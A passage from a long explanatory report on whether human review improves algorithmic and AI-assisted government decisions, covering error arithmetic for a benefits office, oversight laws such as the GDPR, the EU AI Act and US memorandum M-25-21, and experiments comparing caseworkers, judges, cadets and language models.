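The result depends heavily on how the claims are sorted. If the office picked 200 claims for its staff at random, the software would make about 80 errors on the other 800. If staff still erred on 10% of their claims, they would add another 20, and the total would be back at 100 errors. The result depends much less on whether errors by software are considered worse than errors by people. Even if each software error counted three times as much, dividing the claims would still be slightly better than having staff decide them all (a weighted total of 116 against 120).

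A claimant, however, probably cares more about the type of error than about who made it. A wrongful refusal may leave a disabled person without an income, while a wrongful approval costs the government money. If half of the 52 errors are wrongful refusals, and each counts as much as five wrongful approvals, the weighted total is 26 × 5 + 26 = 156.

The office could let the software approve routine claims but never refuse them. Suppose the software would have refused 160 of the 800, 16 of them wrongly. Those 160 now go to staff, who spend 10 minutes on each, leaving 22 minutes for each complex claim. Staff correct 10 of the 16 wrongful refusals but mistakenly approve 8 of the other claims. With less time for the complex claims, they now make 24 errors there, 12 wrongful refusals and 12 wrongful approvals. Including the software's 16 wrongful approvals, the office makes 54 errors, two more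 than before. But only 18 are wrongful refusals, so the weighted total falls from 156 to 126. With these figures, the change is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful approval.

### A simulation with real benefit records

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) applies similar reasoning to food benefits in the United States. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost. Many are considering having experienced staff check cases a second time before the money goes out, but they can't afford to check every case. They can use a risk score to identify cases that probably contain an error. A language model could instead compare the documents in a file with the caseworker's entries and flag a particular discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't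 match the payslip.

Chohlas-Wood simulated both methods on records from government audits, in which auditors had interviewed households again and recorded what went wrong. Flags alone brought 19 of 27 high-error jurisdictions below the target error rate of 6%. They couldn't do more because some errors, such as an applicant's undisclosed job, leave no trace in the file. Risk scores alone succeeded in 25 because staff searched the selected categories in full, but this took a lot of time. Checking the flags first and then searching the riskiest unflagged cases succeeded in 26. Where both this combination and risk scores alone reached the target, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

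Part of that saving follows from the assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one category of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures, but nobody has yet established the real figures. The simulated reviewers also never make a correct payment wrong, so *w* is zero and review can't do harm. A pilot would need to measure *w* as well as *c*.

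### When disagreeing is costly

In the models so far, the reviewer has been free to disagree with the software. In practice, a judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice may face harsh criticism if the defendant then commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who wants what the software's designer wants, except that the judge suffers an extra loss from any mistake that goes against the recommendation.

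Suppose that the harm of jailing somebody needlessly is 1 and the harm of releasing somebody who goes on to offend is 4. The judge should then release anyone whose risk of offending is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the software recommends jail, and ignoring it adds a penalty of 5 when the released person offends, the risk limit for release drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. Defendants whose risk the judge puts between 10% and 20% then go to jail, although they should go free by the designer's own standard of 20%.

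The extra penalty for overriding reduces both *c* and *w* in the break-even rule, because the reviewer overrides less often. The judge in this model has good reasons for every override, so discouraging overrides only does harm, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that advice can even be worse than no advice. Real officials also override because of noise, and discouraging those overrides would help. Before requiring a written justification for each override, an agency should find out which kind its officials mostly make. Lack of time has a similar effect to criticism, since a busy caseworker has to ration overrides.

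One remedy is for the software to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if withholding a recommendation carries no penalty, some way of giving advice always does at least as well as both the person alone and the software alone. But a missing recommendation can also convey information. In the invented benefits office, a routine claim reaches a caseworker only because the software did not approve it, which is almost the same as a recommendation to refuse. Putting those claims in one unlabelled queue with the complex ones would weaken that signal.

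Advice also works better when it focuses on what people don't know. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had 1,083 online participants each make 25 imaginary hiring decisions. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. Participants without advice got 69.5% right. Those who saw the software's best guess about each applicant got 76.2% right, about the same as if they had always followed it. They overrode it about a fifth of the time, but this corrected about as many decisions as it made wrong.

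Because all the engineers were good and participants could see this for themselves, another version of the software ignored the engineers and gave the best advice for the remaining applicants. On its own, this version would have done no better than the first, but participants who used it got 81.6% right, which is synergy. They also overrode it more often. The participants had a chart of how role and personality determined quality, and knew exactly what information the software lacked. Few caseworkers know that much about their software, but agencies could at least tell them which records it doesn't read.

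### When the agency and the official want different things

All these calculations assume that everyone agrees on what counts as an error. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) consider an employment service whose managers choose software to serve certain social goals, while caseworkers make the final decision about who gets training. If caseworkers can override the software without limit, the managers have no control over which goals the service achieves.

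Even a few overrides may matter. Tschiatschek and colleagues trained models on a standard house-price dataset, giving different weights to two fairness goals. Models with quite different weights disagreed in no more than 1% of cases, so a reviewer who changed only that many outputs could in effect replace one set of priorities with another. The result could also mean that the priorities made little difference to most individual decisions, and the dataset had only 506 records, none of them about job seekers. But the conflict is realistic. Managers might want to give training places to people who have been out of work longest, while a caseworker prefers applicants who are likely to find a job soon. Each time the caseworker moves a place from the first group to the second, the managers would see a mistake where the caseworker sees a correction.

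More data on *c* and *w* can't settle that disagreement. If the legislature chose the goal, the caseworker should normally follow it, just as the Boston housing staff should have followed the integration rule. But if an agency configures its software to save money by refusing people who are legally entitled to help, the caseworker's overrides are the lawful decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess note that when goals differ, making overrides burdensome can bring decisions closer to what the software's designer wants, which helps claimants only if the designer wants what the law requires.

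## What laws and policies require of the human

Laws on government AI mostly list the powers a human reviewer must have. Few require an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers correct or introduce, so an agency can obey the law without knowing whether review improves its decisions.

### Decisions made "solely" by software

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, takes the most widely copied approach. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view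 and ask for a human to intervene.

Much depends on how "solely" is interpreted, because it is unclear whether a caseworker who signs every refusal the software recommends has decided anything. European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidance, which Green quotes, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

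The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

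The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, but its reasoning could also apply inside a benefits office. If caseworkers nearly always followed the software's estimates of claimants' chances of qualifying, a court might treat those estimates as the decisions. The agency's best evidence that caseworkers made the decisions would be a record of when and why they departed from the estimates.

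The United Kingdom has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions if they inform the person and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so they would apply to the disability claim. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", though ministers can do so by regulation. Until they do, an agency would presumably have to show who reviewed the file, what they looked at and whether they could have changed the outcome.

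### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act deals with the design of the system as well as the decision. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for welfare, policing, education, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the rule on human oversight, lists what providers must enable a reviewer to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
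- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the body that uses the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when high-risk AI helps to make decisions about them.

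None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of the government uses discussed here and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

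The duty concerning automation bias is weak. A caseworker with four hundred claims to review may be aware of the bias and still lack the time to check each one properly. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that awareness is hard to enforce as a legal duty, and that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring "support", which could be read to include enough time, but it sets no minimum.

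Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

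Nobody yet knows what evidence of compliance will be enough. Providers that follow official technical standards will be presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. For now, organisations asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart, according to an article from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. A checklist could confirm that a caseworker's screen has an override button, but testing whether caseworkers press it at the right times would require planting errors and counting how many they catch.

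### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal decisions into four levels of impact and allows software to decide alone at the lower two. At the upper two, the 2021 wording that Green quotes requires "specific human intervention points" and a human to make the final decision. Agencies demonstrate compliance partly by completing and publishing an impact assessment. The assessment establishes which level applies, but it can't show whether the person making the final decision ever changes the result.

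For American federal agencies, the main document is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, train their operators, provide fail-safes and offer a way to appeal. Agencies were supposed to stop using any system that didn't meet these requirements by 3 April 2026, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive any requirement.

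Washington State's 2020 law on face recognition requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions by trained people with authority to change them. A 2025 Virginia law requires a human decision-maker for bail, sentencing, parole and similar decisions, and lets defendants challenge an AI tool's recommendation. A Virginia judge can meet the requirement for a human decision-maker by making the decision, however much weight the judge gives to a tool's score.

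### Human judgement over force

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on and what it may attack. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every target, though it is often misread that way. The department checks compliance through testing, training and reviews by senior officials before development and again before use. Some human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against very fast attacks are exempt from the senior reviews.

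There is no agreed international equivalent. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva decided on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reported that governments had not decided whether the text would be legally binding.

### How human review can take a system outside the rules

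The safeguards in M-25-21 apply only if an AI system's output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses meet this test, including many in law enforcement, but agency officials can conclude that a particular use doesn't. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has relied heavily on this power. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the AI inventory DHS published in January 2026 listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not. Another 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", in most cases because the AI supposedly played only a supporting role.

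One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to extract addresses from records such as warrants and to produce leads for its officers. The US Department of Homeland Security justifies the classification by arguing that the tool outputs only address data, and that officers "review and validate" the results before deciding what to do.

*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, calls this a loophole. Froude's best example is a border surveillance tower whose software detects movement, estimates whether the object is likely to be a person, and alerts agents. DHS argues that the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

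Froude also argues more broadly that nobody can judge independently once they have seen an AI output. That argument is too broad, because it would make almost any AI tool a principal basis for whatever its user did next. The tower example doesn't depend on it. An agent may be able to dismiss an alert about a stray cow, but the software has already determined what the agent will look at. An article on the legal site Just Security about an earlier version of the policy points out that the test is whether the output is "a" principal basis, so it only has to be an important factor in the decision.

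According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS's July 2026 update to its AI inventory removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the risk-management details the department had previously published. DHS justified downgrading a visa database with face recognition by describing it as an advanced search function. It also moved one airport-security tool up to high-impact.

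Some line like this is necessary, since few people would want an impact assessment for every search box. But when DHS downgrades a system because of human review, the system no longer needs the testing and monitoring that could show whether the review works. DHS can therefore avoid producing that evidence by asserting that the review works.

By contrast, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would base a system's classification on its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A provider could not avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to check the output.

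Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system that would otherwise be high-risk is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. The provider itself judges whether a system qualifies, but it has to document its reasons beforehand, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities on request. The draft guidelines treat linked components as a single system, so that a provider can't split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. Software that summarised the disability file would probably remain high-risk, because the summary would influence how the caseworker examined the claim.

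### Green's survey of 41 policies

DHS's use of the review clause fits a pattern Green described four years earlier. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. Green found them through news stories, academic articles and searches for recent legislation, so they are not a random sample, and some have changed since. Green sorted them by the main requirement or recommendation in each.

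**Twenty of the policies restrict solely automated decisions.** All twenty are laws or bills, and many resemble the GDPR. Twelve of them explicitly let people ask for a human to intervene after the decision.

**Fourteen documents stress human discretion**, including all ten about risk scores. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for instance, defended its child-protection score by pointing out that supervisors had "full discretion" over which calls to investigate.

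Seven of the laws and policies require meaningful human input. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all relevant information instead of depending on its output.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, people can't reliably do what the policies expect. Restricting solely automated decisions has no effect on many of the most controversial systems, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision, and it encourages other agencies to add a token reviewer. A right to human intervention helps only people who know about it and can pursue it after the harm has begun. Discretion is useful only if officials override the algorithm in the right cases, and Green concludes from experiments, examined in the next section, that they usually override it in the wrong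 ones. Green thinks "meaningful" review is little better, because explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

Some guidance treats constant agreement with the software as a sign that the reviewer isn't really checking its output. Green objects that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should fix it or stop using it. Counting overrides also misleads when the software is good, because even a perfect reviewer would rarely override it and might seem to be approving everything without checking.

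The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If it may not change any, judges have no reason to see it. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

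Human oversight also lets agencies promote an algorithm as reliable while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as just a "second opinion" when critics complained. If such a system causes harm, the front-line official becomes what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

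### Evidence before adoption

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in a public report before using it in high-stakes decisions, and doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human and let the software decide. Some uses would be ruled out from the start, and Green cites proposals to ban police face recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by its performance in rigorous and transparent tests.

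| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only humans; algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans; algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

If officials are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if these tests showed that it improved human decisions and that officials could carry out the oversight expected of them. Monitoring would continue after adoption, for instance to see whether officials override the algorithm more often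 for one racial group than another.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must describe a system's intended uses and effects in a public report, and the city council votes after an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes a version of the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes its plan, takes comments and must respond to them.

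This would have made DHS's position much harder to sustain, because the department would have had to support its claims about human review before it could use the tool. But the proposal places the whole burden of proof on the new system. A benefits office with a three-month queue and inconsistent caseworkers doesn't have to justify carrying on as it is. A fairer report would compare the office's current errors and delays with those expected with the software. It might also allow a limited trial, since some effects only appear once officials use a system on real cases.

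### What defenders of review can reply

Crootof and colleagues agree with much of Green's criticism. They call the usual legal response, adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness, the "slap a human in it" strategy. It is the MABA-MABA trap in practice. Laws and policies can encourage this strategy without requiring it. M-25-21, for example, rewards DHS for putting an officer in the loop, whether or not the officer improves the decision.

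They propose regulating the person, the machine and the organisation together, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. Defenders of review can fairly answer that the law has improved since then. Article 26 requires reviewers to have training, authority and support, and the draft guidelines reject the argument DHS relies on. But neither text clearly requires an agency to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

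A second reply is that average accuracy is the wrong measure. A reviewer might add nothing on ordinary cases but stop an absurd result, such as the cut to the Arkansas amputee's care. Such results are too rare to change an average much, but they matter enormously to the person concerned. This is a good argument for giving somebody the power to stop a decision. That power helps only if the reviewer notices the absurd result among hundreds of sensible ones, which an agency can test by planting a few absurd results for the reviewer to find.

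Green's evidence bears least on the reply that reviewers have jobs other than catching errors. The jobs Crootof and colleagues list include explaining decisions, answering for them, protecting people's dignity, and adding friction, which slows a process down. Someone about to lose their home may be entitled to a hearing from another person even if the hearing rarely changes the result. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify which role they have in mind. If the aim is to give a claimant a hearing, the law should require an official to speak to the claimant before the refusal goes out, because a caseworker can sign the software's letter without hearing from the claimant at all.

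## Experiments on how people use AI advice

Laws rarely require agencies to test whether their reviewers catch errors, but researchers have tested this many times. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers, so they can count the errors people correct and the ones people introduce. Researchers can also give the same cases to people alone and to the software alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If caseworkers' scores on a test typically differ from the average by about 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the two averages are 5 points apart. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

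| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

By that convention, the average gain over people alone was medium to large, and the average shortfall against the better of people or AI alone was small. Results varied enormously between experiments, and chance explains very little of this, so the averages can't predict how a particular benefits office would do. The results did depend heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with.

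Two tasks from the review illustrate this. Both used the same design, the same pool of participants and AI that was right 73% of the time. In the first, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55% right alone, barely better than chance, and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. In the second, they identified birds in photographs. They got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy because the combination outperformed both the participants and the AI alone. They must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred pictures.

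Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits both examples. It also suggests that, before designing a review process, an agency could give a few hundred closed files to its officials and its software separately and see which does better.

The type of task mattered too. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When the task was to write or design something, they did better together (0.19), but this average rests on only 34 results and may be due to chance. Deciding a claim is the first type of task, and drafting a letter to the claimant is the second. In most of the decision experiments, the AI gave a complete answer and a person then chose whether to accept it. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI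 separate parts of the task.

### Caseworkers with right and wrong answers

All those experiments predate today's language models, and few involved anything like a benefits office. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) come much closer in *LLMs in social services*. In mid-2025 they tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits and had four years' experience on average. They advise applicants, but government staff with more training in SNAP's rules decide the applications.

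Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions based on errors that government auditors often find. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's answer to each one. The researchers prepared these answers in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

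Caseworkers without the chatbot answered 49% of questions correctly. Those with a poor chatbot (53–73% accurate) got 57% right, those with a better one (80–93%) got 73%, and those with an excellent one (96–100%) got 76%. Caseworkers therefore did better with a chatbot at every level of accuracy, but moving from the better chatbot to the excellent one added only three percentage points. Someone who copied the excellent chatbot's answers would have scored at least 96%. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau".

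Under-reliance is only half of the problem, however. The researchers also compared answers to 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No chatbot | Right suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (4) | 30% right | 75% right | 85% right |
| Medium (11) | 22% right | 54% right | 79% right |
| Hard (20) | 13% right | 22% right | 68% right |
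| All 35 | 19% right | 38% right | 73% right |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly without help. There were only four easy questions, so the exact figures may not mean much, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on the medium questions.

Caseworkers corrected about 19% of the chatbot's wrong answers (*c*) and changed about 27% of its right answers to wrong ones (*w*). By the break-even rule, their review would reduce errors at those rates only if the chatbot were wrong on more than about 59% of the questions. These questions were harder than the test as a whole, but a chatbot would still have to be very inaccurate for this kind of review to be worthwhile.

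The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. Gosciak and colleagues attributed the plateau to a lack of trust, but the caseworkers also trusted wrong answers too much, so encouraging them to trust the chatbot more would have fixed some errors and caused others. They needed a way to tell which answers were right, such as a passage from the policy manual to check them against.

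Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, although in an office they could have checked the manual themselves. 37% of participants failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too, which seems reasonable.

Even with these problems, the trial is a good reason to give caseworkers a chatbot. A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, and caseworkers who saw answers of roughly that accuracy did far better than those who worked alone. But Nava's chatbot got 76% right in a smaller test of open-ended questions, which are the kind clients ask.

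### Advice that fits what people already think

An official's existing beliefs can also affect which advice they follow. In two experiments in the Netherlands in the early 2020s, 1,509 participants made employment decisions about fictional school teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the researchers concluded that participants showed no automation bias.

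The experiments suggest only that people do not give an algorithm's advice special authority merely because it comes from a machine. The comparison would show no difference if people relied too much on algorithms and experts to the same degree, but the teacher would still suffer from a bad prediction.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence occurred whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers later repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and did not find the same pattern. The civil servants may have been unusually careful, because the test took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits.

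In another Dutch experiment, police officers using a mock predictive-policing system tended to follow its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. An experienced officer may well be right to doubt a surprising recommendation. But if officers mostly accept advice they already agree with, even fair recommendations can do little to correct their prejudices.

### Friend or enemy?

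Military decisions leave less time to reconsider. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

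Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answers about 20% of the time, those in the middle about 25%, and those with the most about 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle group to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to be impressed by it but not enough to recognise its limits.

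Half of the recommendations were right, so changing an answer to follow one could correct an error. A better measure is the share of changes that were improvements. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, this share rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. That supports the idea that experience helps, but few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 people in the whole survey answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

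Ability at the task also affected how often people changed their answers on AI advice. People who got every practice aircraft right changed them 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. This is sensible, since the more able group had less need of advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the test from the 2022 survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

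The cadets were less easily misled. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets had a predicted 8% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18% for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the AI had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the young members of the public.

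Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference, but accept that they can't prove this. The cadets volunteered, were more often men, and were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right compared with the public's 52%. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for sex, practice scores and background in AI. That adjustment could not account for the three-year gap between the surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared and young people everywhere had a chance to learn how AI goes wrong.

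The paper also reports that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", or rejection of correct AI advice, in about 45% of rounds. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count everyone who kept their first answer after receiving correct advice, including people whose first answer already agreed with it. Only about half the advice was correct, so if these were all real rejections, cadets would have rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figure is therefore poor evidence that soldiers distrust AI.

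### Judges and language models on the same cases

In another kind of experiment, researchers give the same problem to officials and to a language model separately, to help establish which does better alone. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges had each decided an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. A general had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the main issue was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" towards its crimes.

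Different judges saw different versions of the case. An earlier decision by the same court supported either upholding or overturning the conviction, and the defendant either deeply regretted the violence or publicly mocked the court. The precedent was legally relevant, but the defendant's attitude was not supposed to be.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, tended to follow the precedent and was largely unaffected by the defendant's attitude. The same was true of 91 law students who had taken the same test. The judges tended to respond to the defendant's attitude and were largely unaffected by the precedent. When the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, whereas the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. However, only about eight judges saw each version of the case, and the precedent was persuasive but not binding. GPT-4o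 also worked from its own summaries of the two longest documents, because the originals were too long for it.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case about a car accident. A badly injured passenger sued the driver, who was her friend. The court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time would limit her to $250,000. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

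The answer depended on where the court sat. A Wyoming court had to follow a rule applying the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court had to follow a looser standard applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treated this as the state where both friends lived at the time. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. In the original experiment, 61 federal judges did so in 52% of cases.

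The judges gave the expected answer about 32 percentage points less often under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule. But Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct answer, so judges who gave a different answer weren't necessarily wrong. One judge, for instance, chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas, which seems a reasonable use of discretion.

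Many judges may also have thought the limit on damages unjust. They applied it in 31% of cases, although it was part of the expected answer in 46%. The Kansas Supreme Court struck the limit down as unconstitutional in 2019, after the experiment. Even so, Wyoming's rule required judges to apply Kansas law, including the limit, when the accident happened in Kansas. Only about a third did so when the passenger was sympathetic. The rest had either made a mistake or declined to apply the law, and a defendant who lost $500,000 as a result would have good reason to complain.

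Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party this time, so the judges' behaviour in the war-crimes case may not be typical.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75% and GPT-4.1 in 50%. Unlike the judges, whose errors were more spread out, GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, perhaps because it always chose the state where the friends lived. An agency that had tested GPT-4.1 only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors, and could then have relied on it for Wyoming cases, where it was always wrong.

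### Who gets housing first

The accident case included all the relevant law and facts, and in Wyoming at least it had a correct answer. Decisions about homelessness are less clear-cut. *Beyond Automation* (Pokharel, 2025) describes a test in which Llama 3, DeepSeek and other language models used real records from St. Louis to rank people seeking help by how urgently they needed it. The rankings differed widely between models, and even between runs of the same model. They also differed from the city's vulnerability scores and from caseworkers' decisions.

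If a client's place in the queue depends on which run the agency happened to use, the agency has treated that client arbitrarily, whatever the right order is. The models in this test date from 2024 and had no special preparation for the task, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But consistent answers can still be wrong, as GPT-4.1's were in the accident case, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a scarce flat should go to the person in the worst condition or the person it would help most.

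Pokharel and colleagues also studied what caseworkers add, using the St. Louis records, which came from a time when no strict formula decided who got which kind of help. They found simple rules that reproduced most of the caseworkers' decisions, then examined the cases in which the caseworkers had departed from those rules. These departures mostly concerned households that the caseworkers considered less vulnerable, and they benefited clients more than random departures would have.

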